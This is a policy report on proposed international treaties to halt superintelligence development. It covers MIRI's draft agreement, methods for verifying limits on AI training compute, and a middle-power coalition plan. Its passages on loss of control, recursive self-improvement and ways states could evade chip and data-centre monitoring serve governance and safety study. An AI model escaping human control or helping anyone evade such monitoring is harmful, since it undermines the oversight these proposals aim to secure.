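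Better training methods would weaken these limits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 10²⁴ in about four years. Article VIII therefore also restricts research on better general-purpose training methods, on training spread across many small sites, and on more efficient AI chips. Such chips would be easier to hide because they use less electricity.

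Members could keep running existing models, on the assumption that these cannot do much of the banned research themselves. Scher and colleagues thought this assumption reasonable in August 2025. But according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), China's main AI standards body wrote in September 2026 that the technology had shown a self-accelerating trend that included "recursive self-improvement". If the standards body is right, members would also have to control what existing models do, which the team says would require more invasive checks.

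### Two governments in charge

An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. The two would have to agree on every decision, and each could veto the detailed limits proposed by a technical body. In an emergency, the head of that body could change the limits for thirty days without asking them. Other members could recommend amendments but not vote on them. A state that joined would therefore consent in advance to whatever rules the United States and China later agreed on.

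The articles set no minimum number of ratifications for the agreement to take effect. But the Council cannot work without both the United States and China, so in practice the agreement could start once those two countries had ratified it.

An earlier draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, spread power more widely. It appeared on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Its council would have had 15 members, made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states. All parties would have met at least once a year, with one vote each. Scher and colleagues defend their smaller council on the grounds that it reflects who leads in AI and can change rules quickly. They would let other powerful states join it, though each would bring another veto.

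The proposal is in one respect fairer than the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, because the United States and China would obey the same training limits as everyone else. But their inspectors would have a say over even modest projects abroad. A cluster of 16 H100s is about as large as a well-funded university laboratory's, according to MIRI's *Summary*. A Brazilian laboratory that wanted to train a model on such a cluster for more than about a week would need permission from both an American and a Chinese official. The technical body would also pass everything it learned to both governments. Military and intelligence sites could get lighter inspections, which the authors admit other members might find unfair.

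### What outside states would lose

Under the MIRI Technical Governance Team's proposal, a member could keep its AI chips, under supervision, and would normally get approval to buy more. Members could also use the coalition's computing clusters for socially beneficial purposes, and rich members would share poorer members' costs.

Under Article VI, members would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the equipment for making them, to outside states. Even ordinary advanced chips, defined broadly enough to include the processors in phones and laptops, would need authorisation. Outside states could still rent computing power in member countries, because inspectors would be monitoring those chips anyway. That weakens the incentive to join, since a country that wanted AI only for its hospitals and schools could stay out and rent computing power there. Scher and colleagues say members could ban such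 rentals too if they needed to.

The team would also have members ban imports of AI services from outside states, although no article requires this.

Article VIII also forbids members to fund, host, supervise, teach or publish prohibited research, or to supply controlled chips and tools for it. This ban on assistance is meant for cases such as a company in one country that hires a worker in a second to operate chips in a third. The team reads it as covering members' citizens and companies anywhere in the world. But the article binds only governments, and requires each to prevent prohibited research "within its jurisdiction". To reach a citizen working abroad, a government would probably have to make such work a crime under its own law.

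### Protective actions

Article XII covers attempts to build superintelligence by members or outside states. Members would normally begin with trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If these failed, or in an emergency, a member could take what the article calls protective actions, such as sabotaging a project through a cyber operation, seizing its chips, or destroying AI hardware by military force.

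A single member could act on "credible evidence" that a state was trying to build superintelligence or was about to. Article II presumes that a developer has this aim if it breaks the training limits without permission. An outside state that trained a model as large as DeepSeek-V3 could therefore become a target, even though it had never accepted the limits.

The attacker would have to publish its reasons, its targets and its conditions for stopping. It could not take territory or try to change the other state's government. The Executive Council would review the action afterwards. But because the Council decides by consensus, the United States or China could apparently block a finding against itself.

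The draft bases these actions on the right of self-defence, but many lawyers would not accept that this right applies against a data centre that has not been used in an attack. Members would promise not to treat a protective action as aggression, but an outside state would not have made that promise and could respond as it would to any other attack.

Scher and colleagues answer that leaders who understood the threat would probably use force anyway, and that stating the terms in advance would strengthen deterrence and limit abuse. MIRI adds that the agreement offers alternatives to force, such as inspections and a procedure for disputes. These would benefit members more than outside states, which would have no right to use them. For example, a member suspected of a violation could show that it was complying by admitting inspectors within 24 hours.

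If the target had nuclear weapons, a strike on its data centres could start a nuclear war. Someone who thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone may accept that risk, but someone who thinks superintelligence is distant or controllable would see the strike as an unprovoked attack.

### Leaving the agreement

Article XV lets a member withdraw on the same grounds as the non-proliferation treaty does, but requires twelve months' notice instead of three. During that year the member must hand over its larger chip clusters and chip-making equipment, or make them permanently inoperable, so it could not keep its equipment as North Korea did. It would also remain exposed to protective actions. Scher and colleagues found no earlier treaty that demands this much of a departing state.

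These terms might work on a small country that imports its chips. They would be much harder to enforce against the United States or China, whose departure would probably end the agreement. The paper mentions stronger options that the draft agreement leaves out. The two powers could install switches that let each permanently disable the other's clusters, or use chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing a licence. If a country's hospitals, banks and armed forces had come to depend on AI, either option would give a rival power over them, so both governments would have strong reasons to refuse.

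### The harms outsiders cause, and the remedies

The MIRI Technical Governance Team lists many ways outside states could undermine the halt, some of which don't involve trying to build superintelligence. The table pairs the main ones with the team's remedies.

| Harm | Proposed remedy | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Members must pay to monitor outside states, even harmless ones | The United States and China join early and do much of the work; members share intelligence | Sharing intelligence about outside states is voluntary |
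| Members or their companies move banned research abroad | The duty not to assist, interviews with researchers, auditors in high-risk organisations, protection for whistleblowers | A few people with ordinary computers are hard to detect |
| Researchers emigrate | Paid work in safer fields, discouragement of travel, the threat of arrest | An outside state can refuse to hand them over |
| Less careful companies undercut members' companies | Import bans on AI services | The bans are not in the articles and protect only members' own markets |
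| Research in outside states reduces the number of chips needed | Diplomatic pressure and lower limits | Lower limits would bring ever more ordinary computers under control |
| A state makes a dash for superintelligence | Denial of chips, then protective actions | The state may already have the chips, or be able to deter an attack |

The remedy for monitoring costs is probably the strongest, because the United States and China already run large intelligence services and would want to watch for dangerous projects anyway.

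The plan's remedies are weakest for research. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) called verification of the research ban one of the plan's weak points. The team estimates that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier models. Governments could conceivably track so few people, but an outside state would need to recruit only some of them.

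The team estimates that in a dash, a site with the computing power of 10,000 H100s would reach the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in a little over a day and 10²⁶ FLOP in about four months. Members would have that long to notice the project, agree on what they had seen and stop it. Destroying all AI chips and the factories that make them would give members far more warning, since a state might need a decade or more to rebuild the industry. The team decided against this because it would also end the safe uses of AI.

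### Curbs on research and lost benefits

Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". They point to a 1946 American law that treats information about making nuclear weapons as secret as soon as anyone produces it, even outside government. The courts have never settled whether this violates freedom of speech. Similar restrictions on AI research would affect many more people, because far more of the relevant knowledge is already public and in private companies. Under their proposal, national agencies would punish banned research, while American and Chinese officials could interview researchers and monitor where they worked.

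Critics could reasonably fear that governments would use these powers for other purposes. The authors reply that the present course is more dangerous, because a group of perhaps one to ten people could gain unrivalled power by building a superintelligence that obeyed them. But this danger arises only if developers solve the alignment problem, and the authors think developers are not on track to solve it in time. Surveillance of researchers would begin as soon as the agreement took effect.

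The halt would also prevent whatever contributions more capable models could have made to medicine, science and economic growth. Existing models would remain available, and research on specialised AI for tasks such as drug discovery could continue. Its proponents accept that the agreement would impose costs on industry and financial markets, and that the United States would give up its lead. Scher compared the roughly $10 billion market for CFCs in the 1980s with Nvidia's stock-market value of $4 trillion in 2025. Annual sales and a company's share value aren't directly comparable, and his own rough estimate was that the AI industry is thirty times larger than the CFC industry was.

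Some researchers hope that a short pause would be enough, because AI could do much of the alignment research. Scher and colleagues think this might work but call it an irresponsible gamble. Early systems might be too weak to solve the problem, and systems strong enough to solve it might already be unsafe.

### Whether the coalition could control the inputs

The case for the agreement depends on three claims: that the United States and China would together control what AI development needs, that they could bring in or suppress everyone else, and that they would want to.

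The claim about inputs is the strongest. American companies, mainly Nvidia, design most AI chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print them. Two or three companies make most of the specialised memory that AI chips need. China is the country most likely to build a rival supply chain, so its membership would remove the main alternative supplier.

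The United States and China do not control all of these companies, however, and would need the cooperation of at least Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea. Taiwan is the most delicate case, since Beijing regards it as part of China and would be unlikely to accept it as a party. The paper suggests copying the arrangement under which Taiwan, which is outside the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, accepts IAEA inspections through an agreement with the agency and the United States.

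Controls on new chips also don't cover those already sold. The team estimates that smugglers have taken chips equivalent to between 100,000 and a million H100s into China despite American restrictions. In a joint coalition, China would have to find those chips itself and convince the United States that it had found them all. How long members could keep their advantage over outside states depends on how quickly old chips wear out and methods improve.

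### Whether it could bring in the rest

A halt by the United States and China alone would not last. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if only the United States paused, and that the next country would catch up in a couple of years if both paused.

They expect nearly all other states to join, because most countries with many AI chips depend heavily on trade with the United States, China or both. This is plausible, because a coalition of the two largest economies would start much closer to Barrett's tipping point for trade bans than a group of small states. If the United States and China agreed, only Britain, France and Russia would be likely to veto Security Council action against an outside state.

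The MIRI Technical Governance Team calls North Korea and Iran good examples of how the world can deal with states that pursue dangerous technology. Both are poor examples of prevention, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge for North Korea, because a determined government can accept great hardship for something it considers essential. The AI coalition would have one advantage over the countries that sanctioned North Korea, in that advanced chips are much harder to make at home than plutonium. It could therefore tolerate a hostile outsider as long as that state had few chips and could not develop dangerous AI without them.

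### Whether the two governments would want a halt

The authors say that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to agree to a halt. They think this would change if leaders understood the danger, and that even a 10 percent chance of extinction should be enough reason to stop. But one country stopping reduces that chance only if the other stops too. Even a government that feared superintelligence might race if it expected its rival to cheat or thought it would be more careful than its rival.

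MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the agreement to a wartime alliance between enemies. Britain and the United States fought alongside the Soviet Union against Germany, and China's Nationalists and Communists suspended their civil war to resist Japan. At its peak, the Second World War cost the United States over 40 percent of its annual economic output. On this view, governments that saw superintelligence as an equally serious threat would put their rivalry aside and accept large costs.

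The essay also uses the comparison to distinguish the proposal from non-proliferation, which tries to keep a dangerous technology out of the wrong hands. The policy researcher Helen Toner has described how hard this is to do while the most advanced models keep improving. MIRI agrees, and concludes that the leading powers, too, must stop improving those models.

MIRI admits people could object that the threat from superintelligence is not yet clear, not external and perhaps not something an alliance can defeat. The lack of visibility seems to me the most serious of these problems, because Britain and China could see the armies attacking them, while the first undeniable evidence of a dangerous superintelligence might come too late. Wartime alliances also lasted years rather than decades, and the Chinese parties returned to civil war after Japan's defeat. A successful halt would prevent the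 events that might keep governments afraid.

Chinese leaders have spoken about the danger more openly than American ones. According to MIRI's list of Chinese statements, Xi Jinping called in July 2026 for measures "to forestall loss of control" and for keeping AI under human control. The prominent Chinese scientist Yi Zeng has warned of human extinction and signed a 2023 call to pause large AI experiments. But none of the official statements on the list supports a halt to training, and most are compatible with regulating AI while continuing to build it.

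In the United States, pressure has come mostly from outside government. Scher and colleagues report that tens of thousands of people signed a statement in late 2025 calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public supports it. MIRI reports that AI chief executives and over a thousand employees have since called for a possible slowdown. American officials did begin to open a dialogue with China on AI safeguards in 2026, apparently because the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed them, according to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*. In May, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment called 2026 a much better time for such talks than 2024, but Trump rejected cooperation in October.

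Scher and colleagues do not expect the two governments to adopt the whole draft at once. They sketch a path in which the two first promise not to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals, and start tracking their own chips. The governments would then set up secure lines between senior officials and warn each other of large training runs. They would test inspection methods together and negotiate limits only later. Even the early steps would need officials who understand the models and have the authority to negotiate. In June 2026 neither government had an institution that combined technical testing with authority over national security, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026).

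## Checking that members keep to limits on AI training

Neither the United States nor China would be likely to accept a halt to AI training without a way to tell whether the other was complying. The MIRI plan, for example, would cap a training run at 10²⁴ FLOP. A chip that sustains 400 trillion operations a second performs 1.44 × 10¹⁸ in an hour, so a run would reach the cap after about 694,000 chip-hours. A member with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours each month, and inspectors would have to account for 99 percent of those chip-hours to rule out a forbidden run in that month. A run spread over a year would use less than 0.1 percent of the year's chip-hours.

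A higher ceiling on training compute would be easier to check. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying AI agreements, two of which set the ceiling at 10²⁷ FLOP. That leaves a thousand times as much room for error as a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP. Whatever the ceiling, members have to bring new chips under monitoring, make sure that monitored chips are used within the rules, and find undeclared chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for undeclared chips to fail first as ceilings are lowered.

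The table lists the main methods of checking. Most of its time estimates come from Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), which assumes strong political support and a cheating state that might spend billions of dollars evading the checks.

| Method | What it shows | Time needed, as of late 2024 | What the member reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
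| Chip registry and on-site counts | How many chips a member has declared, who owns them and where they are | Under a year, given access | Size and location of its data centres |
| Location signals from chips | Roughly where a chip is | Two to four years | Approximate location |
| Re-running part of the logged work | Whether the operator's log is true | Unclear, because it needs a data centre that both sides trust | Code and weights, but only to a sealed computer |
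| Limits on communication between groups of chips | That the groups cannot easily train one model together | Little, since existing equipment needs only small changes | Network layout, but no code |
| Secure processor attached to each chip | Whatever facts about the chip's work members agree to report | Two to three years if added to existing chips, three to five if built in | In principle, only those facts |
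| Interviews and whistleblowers | Violations that staff know about | Ready now | Potentially any secret that staff know |

### From the factory to the data centre

Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips, according to Scher and Thiergart. Inspectors could record each chip as it left the factory, and companies would log every later transfer until the chip reached a registered data centre. Inspectors there would check a random sample of chips against the registry and install cameras to show whether anyone removed them. Koopmanschap and Barten think this part of the system would keep working even if the limit on training were lowered. Members could stop production at any factory they could not monitor, and a factory for advanced chips is for now too large and complex to build in secret.

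Chips already in use are harder to trace. The research group Epoch AI used public information to match 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the others, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. About a thousand of those chips, gathered in one place, could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in a month. Governments could probably trace more chips than Epoch AI did, because they can demand sales records.

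A chip could also help prove its location. A trusted server sends it a message, the chip signs its reply with a secret key stored inside it, and the server times the exchange. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,000 kilometres of the server. A slow connection can make the chip seem farther away than it is, but never closer. The method fails if someone extracts the key, because another device could then answer in the chip's place. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips would protect their keys against a government that physically held the chips.

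Location checks made practical progress in 2026, though to enforce American export controls rather than a treaty. Nvidia now offers Fleet Intelligence, software that monitors data-centre chips and uses cryptography to confirm that nobody has altered them. On 1 December, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026), the company said it would require "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use the software to verify their chips' identity and location for audits by the US Commerce Department.

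The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require checks on where advanced chips are, using inspections, company statements or signals from the chips. The American chip industry's association called the requirements "potentially infeasible" in March. But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them, though he has nothing in writing. Even if the requirements are feasible, China would have little reason to trust reports that an American company's software sends to the American government, so a treaty would need a system that both sides could examine.

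### Confirming what the chips are doing

Inspectors cannot tell from a count of chips whether they are being used to answer customers' questions or to train a forbidden model. Switching the chips off would rule out forbidden training on them, but members would also lose the permitted uses of AI.

Partial re-running lets inspectors check how chips are being used while the chips keep working. The operator logs every job in enough detail for someone else to repeat it. Inspectors pick entries at random and repeat those jobs in a separate data centre that both sides trust, to see whether the results match. They also add up the chip-hours in the log and compare the total with what the chips could have supplied. Sampling means that inspectors need to repeat only a small share of the jobs. If 1 percent of the entries were false and every check were reliable, 300 random checks would have a 95 percent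 chance of finding at least one false entry.

The trusted data centre is the difficult part, because a model's code and weights have to enter it, and a government may guard these as closely as the location of its nuclear weapons. Cryptography offers some help by letting one country run an agreed program on its private data and show another the result, with proof that the right program ran on the right data, according to the legal and security publication Lawfare. But both countries still need confidence in the machines that run the program, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

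They think limiting communication between chips is more promising in the near term. An operator would divide its cluster into groups of, say, 128 chips. Chips could exchange data quickly within a group, but the group's connection to the outside would be fast enough only for text answers and too slow for the constant updates that groups need to train one model together. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing any code. However, the limits might also block harmless services that handle images or video, and new training methods might need less communication. The limits would also work better with a higher ceiling on training compute. A single group of 128 chips would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven and a half months without outside help, so inspectors would still have to check what each group was doing.

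*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording everything that enters or leaves a cluster. Devices on the cables would compute hashes, short codes that change if the data changes but do not reveal the data. Inspectors would keep the hashes and could later challenge the operator to feed the data behind some of them into a sealed facility, which would check for compliance and report only the result.

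Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* contains a fuller draft design. The equipment is meant to fit existing chips, take weeks or months to deploy, and cost less than 10 percent as much as the hardware it monitors, but nobody has yet met these targets. Cankaya, who works at MIRI, doubts that checking total training computation is enough, because the total indicates little about what a model can do or how people use it. He wants evidence of every piece of work the chips perform, which would let members check many other rules but would make the system more intrusive.

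### Hardware that can enforce the rules

A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, is a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip in a protective case. If anyone tampers with the case, the chip permanently stops working. The processor could count the chip's operations, compare the chip's memory with the operator's log or control which other chips it communicates with. It could also enforce the ceiling directly, through renewable operating licences like those the MIRI paper mentions.

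Each side would suspect the other of building a secret bypass into the device. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of a series on this hardware, suggest that two rival blocs could each supply a processor, and that the device could lock if the processors' outputs differed. They also suggest that inspectors thoroughly test about one in every thousand finished devices. If someone slipped 1,000 altered devices into production, inspectors would have a 63 percent chance of testing at least one of them.

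Operating licences would also give whoever controlled them power over other countries' AI services. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. A device that only reported violations would not give anyone this power, but members would then have to agree on a penalty.

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of checking, each of which should eventually be able to verify compliance on its own. The three technical layers are security features inside chips, taps on the connections between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues outline a plausible answer to every technical problem they identify, but warn that states could probably get around the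 technical layers until research has made substantial progress. They also designed the system for projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so the MIRI ceiling would require closer monitoring than they planned for.

Engineers have started building parts of such systems. The hardware company Amodo is preparing a pilot of network taps and re-running on a rack of Nvidia chips, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. The company Lucid Computing runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the mechanisms and publishes the results, including failures. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to support "an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for slowing AI development, according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing'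 of development* (2026). Tests on a few racks are still far from verifying compliance with rules on data centres, but the Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concluded that states could do this within a few years if they made a serious effort.

### Sites that nobody declared

These technical checks apply only to chips that inspectors know about. Satellites can reliably find undeclared data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for 10,000 H100s, because the cooling equipment is unusual for buildings of that size. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, an image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. Electricity records have a similar weakness, since a smaller site uses about as much power as many ordinary businesses. Intelligence agencies may do better than these public studies suggest, but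 a government that hid a site would make their task harder.

The MIRI ceiling is far too low to enforce by satellite, because a site with only 1,000 H100s could reach it in a month. Scher and Thiergart would therefore rely mainly on tracking chips. They think searching for secret data centres might work if the concern were sites with more than 50,000 chips.

At smaller sites, members would depend more on people who knew about the violation. Scher and colleagues hope that some participants in a secret project would report it because they feared superintelligence. Members could also pay whistleblowers, although a government might see this as bribing its citizens to betray it. Interviews are another simple method with precedents in arms control. Whether either works depends on how many people know the secret, how loyal they are and how well they lie. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*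 (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check a ban on research, including search warrants and reviews of training code, but some are not ready and others may prove undesirable.

Even advocates of a verified pause disagree about secret projects. In Plan A, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, the United States and China count each other's chips and pause frontier development from 2035 to 2040. *Additional research for Plan A* reports that team members had different intuitions about secret projects and that the team remains substantially uncertain about them.

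Somebody would also have to combine these clues. Uppsala University (2026) proposes a new inspectorate that would use data about power grids, chip exports and cloud services. It would be modelled partly on the body that oversees the ban on chemical weapons. That body's procedures date from 1997 and still largely work, but procedures for AI would need constant revision because the technology changes every 6 to 24 months.

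### Penalties, false alarms and the choice to join

The quality of these checks also affects which states join. Suppose a member could gain 10 by cheating. The checks catch a cheat with probability p, but they also wrongly accuse an honest member with probability 0.1. In both cases the accused state pays a penalty F. On average, an honest member loses 0.1F and a cheat ends up with 10 − pF. Honesty therefore pays if

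(p − 0.1)F ≥ 10.

If the checks catch half of all cheats, the penalty must be at least 25 to deter cheating, and an honest member loses 2.5 on average to false accusations. If they catch only a fifth, the penalty must be at least 100, and the honest member's average loss rises to 10. A state that valued membership at 5 would then stay out even if it did not intend to cheat. Better detection reduces the expected loss from joining because a smaller penalty is enough to deter cheats.

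The penalty therefore has an upper limit as well as a lower one. For the state that values membership at 5, the upper limit is 50, because with a larger penalty the average loss from false accusations would exceed the value of membership. If the checks catch half of all cheats, any penalty between 25 and 50 deters cheating and keeps that state in the agreement. If they catch a fifth, the penalty needed to deter cheating is above 50, so that state would not stay in.

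Membership is also worth more when the agreement covers more of the world's AI computing power. Suppose membership is worth 20 if the agreement covers all of it, and proportionally less otherwise. With a one-half chance of detection, a state would gain by joining once the agreement covered more than 12.5 percent, but with a one-fifth chance, that threshold would rise to 50 percent. Poor verification makes an agreement harder to start, much as a high tipping point did in the ozone example.

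Adding more checks can leave honest members worse off. Three independent methods that each catch 20 percent of cheats would together catch 49 percent. But if each also had a 10 percent chance of falsely accusing an honest member, the chance of at least one false accusation would be 27 percent. The penalty needed to deter cheating could fall from 100 to about 46, yet an honest member's average loss from false accusations would rise from 10 to 12.5. If members investigated every alarm and cut the overall false accusation rate to 10 percent without letting more cheats escape, a smaller penalty would be enough, and the average loss would fall to about 2.6.

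How members handle a suspicious result may matter as much as how many sensors they install. Cankaya points out that a mismatch in the records could come from cheating, faulty hardware or a software error. If members always excuse it as a malfunction, cheats have little to fear, but if they always treat it as a violation, the agreement will soon collapse. He recommends that members agree in advance on steps for revealing more information until they can establish the cause. That would probably persuade more states to join than a harsher penalty would, though it would take time.

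Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) uses an economic model to examine how long a pause between two rival countries can last. Cooperation can last only while the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from the pause. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that cheated could catch up with the leader faster, and the other country would have less time to respond. In Gan's example, the follower would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause but less than 6 after two years. Cooperation becomes unsustainable after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to almost 32 months, while doubling it makes cooperation unsustainable from the start.

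The numbers are illustrative and depend on the assumption that computing power doubles every six months. In such a model, an agreement that also limited new chips would last longer. Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses, not the security a country may lose by letting a rival look inside its data centres. For the United States and China, that loss of security could matter more.

*Treaty-Following AI* suggests that states could reduce the need for intrusive monitoring by designing their AI agents to refuse any instruction that would violate a particular treaty. Scher and Thiergart think developers could probably achieve something like this for existing systems after a few years of research, but that doing so for far more capable systems might be as hard as the alignment problem. Members would still have to check that every state was using the compliant agents.

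### What members can learn about outside states

An outside state has no duty to admit inspectors or install monitoring devices. Members can use only methods that do not need its consent, such as satellites, customs data, financial intelligence and whistleblowers. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) includes all four. Aircraft could take closer pictures than satellites, but the state can close its airspace. Its electricity companies can also refuse to share their records.

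Satellite images can reveal a large data centre's main halls, cooling equipment, generators and construction progress. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* used such images to study sites in the United Arab Emirates and Tennessee, and found inconsistencies between companies' announcements and what was visible on the ground. A 100-megawatt site could hold about 100,000 H100s, enough to reach 10²⁴ FLOP in seven hours, but the images cannot show which chips are inside or whether they are training a forbidden model or translating documents.

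Foreign companies may know more about the computing done in outside states. Weijers, Veld and Baker examined 775 data-centre projects outside the United States and found that American companies operate 48 percent of them, measured by investment. If the United States were a member, it could require those companies to report what they ran in outside states. This would help detect private customers who broke the rules, but a government planning a secret project would probably use its own data centre.

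Members can also estimate how many chips an outside state could have. If records showed that it had bought 5,000 and could not make its own, the state would need about six days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP and 19 months to reach 10²⁶. Members could not stop it from breaking their ceiling, but they would know roughly how long they had before it could train a much larger model. Smuggling would make the estimate too low, and an outside state with its own chip industry, such as China if it stayed out, could keep its output secret.

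National intelligence agencies could fill some of these gaps by intercepting communications or recruiting people inside a project. Under the MIRI draft, the technical body would rely mainly on members for such intelligence. But an agency may withhold its evidence from other governments to protect its sources, and those governments may not believe its conclusions without seeing the evidence. Cankaya cites the overconfident assessment that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction as a warning against escalating on ambiguous technical evidence.

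The MIRI draft would let members attack an outside state on "credible evidence". This is a serious problem because evidence about outside states is the weakest. One remedy would be to let a state invite inspectors without joining, as Taiwan does for its nuclear facilities. A government that objected to the agreement but had no forbidden project could then prove that it had none.

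## A proposed agreement that starts without the United States and China

The MIRI draft can work only if the United States and China both join. In a 2025 paper from the AI safety organisations Conjecture and ControlAI, Amadori, Alfour, Miotti and Behrens proposed starting with the middle powers, states with economic weight that do not lead in AI. These states would agree to prevent superintelligence and then put growing pressure on other states to do the same. At the start, the states outside the agreement would include the United States and China, the two countries most able to build superintelligence.

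ControlAI is still campaigning for a ban. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Miotti (2026) argues that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity.

### Why a middle power might take the risk

The proposal builds on the same group's *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, which examines what happens if countries don't coordinate. That paper assumes that AI will eventually do most AI research, so the leading country's advantage keeps growing. The race between superpowers then ends in one of three ways: a country that is falling behind attacks the leader's AI programme and starts a major war, the winner loses control of its AI, or the winner keeps control and gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead so large that no rival can resist it.

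Middle powers have little chance of winning such a race. They could ally with a superpower, a strategy called the "Vassal's Wager" in the model. It succeeds only if the superpower wins, avoids a catastrophic war, keeps control of its AI and respects its ally's sovereignty. If each of these four outcomes independently had a 70 percent chance, the chance of all four would be only 24 percent.

This argument is much weaker if AI progress levels off before AI can automate research. The group concedes that outcomes are then harder to predict, and an alliance with a superpower would look much as it does today. Even with fast progress, the leader may not pull away. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that some analysts think espionage would keep the leader's rivals close.

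### What members would do

Members would control exports of AI hardware and software to outside states and restrict imports of AI services from them. An outside state could escape these measures by joining a verification system. Amadori and colleagues suggest using the limits and inspections in the MIRI draft for this system.

If an outside state continued its research, the penalties would rise with the danger of that research. Members would first tighten export controls, then impose targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes, and finally cut the state off from their economies. The agreement would list the penalty for each breach in advance, and all members would act at the same time. The outside state would know what to expect and would have no single government to blame and punish.

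In extreme cases, members could also claim a right of self-defence. The agreement would declare the most dangerous AI research an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack. But members cannot change the UN Charter by agreement among themselves, so this claim would meet the same legal objection as the MIRI draft's protective actions.

The import restrictions could harm members from the first day, because most of the leading models are American or Chinese. A German hospital that relied on an American model might have to switch to a weaker one. Members of the ozone treaty had an easier time because their own companies made the substitutes for CFCs.

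### The 20 percent threshold

The agreement would take effect once its signatories had at least 20 percent of world GDP and 20 percent of world population. Until then, they would have no duty to impose penalties. Amadori and colleagues chose thresholds high enough to put pressure on a superpower but low enough for the agreement to take effect without one.

The table uses rounded figures for 2025. World output that year was about $117 trillion at market exchange rates, and the world population was about 8.2 billion.

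| Grouping | Share of world GDP | Share of world population | Reaches the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 18% | 5% | No |
| European Union and India | 21% | 23% | Yes |
| European Union, United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia | 30% | 9% | No |
| The grouping above plus Brazil, Indonesia, Nigeria and Pakistan | 34% | 21% | Yes |
| India, Brazil, Indonesia, Nigeria and Pakistan | 7% | 30% | No |

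The EU and India together would have just enough of world GDP. If Germany, France or Italy stayed out, the remaining countries' share would fall below 20 percent. The EU also adopts sanctions by unanimous vote, so one reluctant government could hold up a penalty that was supposed to be automatic.

India matters most for the population requirement. Without India, the rich democracies would need several of the most populous developing countries to meet it, and those countries' interests in AI differ widely. India could therefore demand special terms, as it did from the nuclear suppliers.

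### From a small coalition to a lone holdout

Amadori and colleagues expect membership to become more attractive as the coalition grows, because staying out would mean losing more trade. Eventually a superpower could do its rival great harm by joining, since the rival would then face most of the world alone. The last holdouts would give in and join the verification system.

Governments first have to want the agreement enough to reach the threshold. Leicht argues in *The Awareness Gap* that middle powers do not understand how far and how fast AI is advancing. The Norwegian-Finnish declaration suggests that awareness has since improved, but endorsing a declaration is much easier than giving up American AI services.

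The coalition then has to survive while it is small. In the ten-state ozone example, trade bans would drive members out of a coalition that is below the tipping point. That example overstates the risk for an AI agreement, because a country with no frontier AI company gives up little by promising not to build superintelligence, and the first trade restrictions would cover only AI. But mild restrictions also put little pressure on outsiders. The coalition would have to keep the burden on its members low enough that they stay, while eventually putting enough pressure on a superpower to change its position.

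American exports to the EU and India were worth roughly 2.5 percent of American output in 2024, or just over 3 percent with exports to China included. Losing certain imports, such as Dutch chip-making machines, would hurt more. Even so, a government that expected to win a decisive advantage might well accept these losses for a few years.

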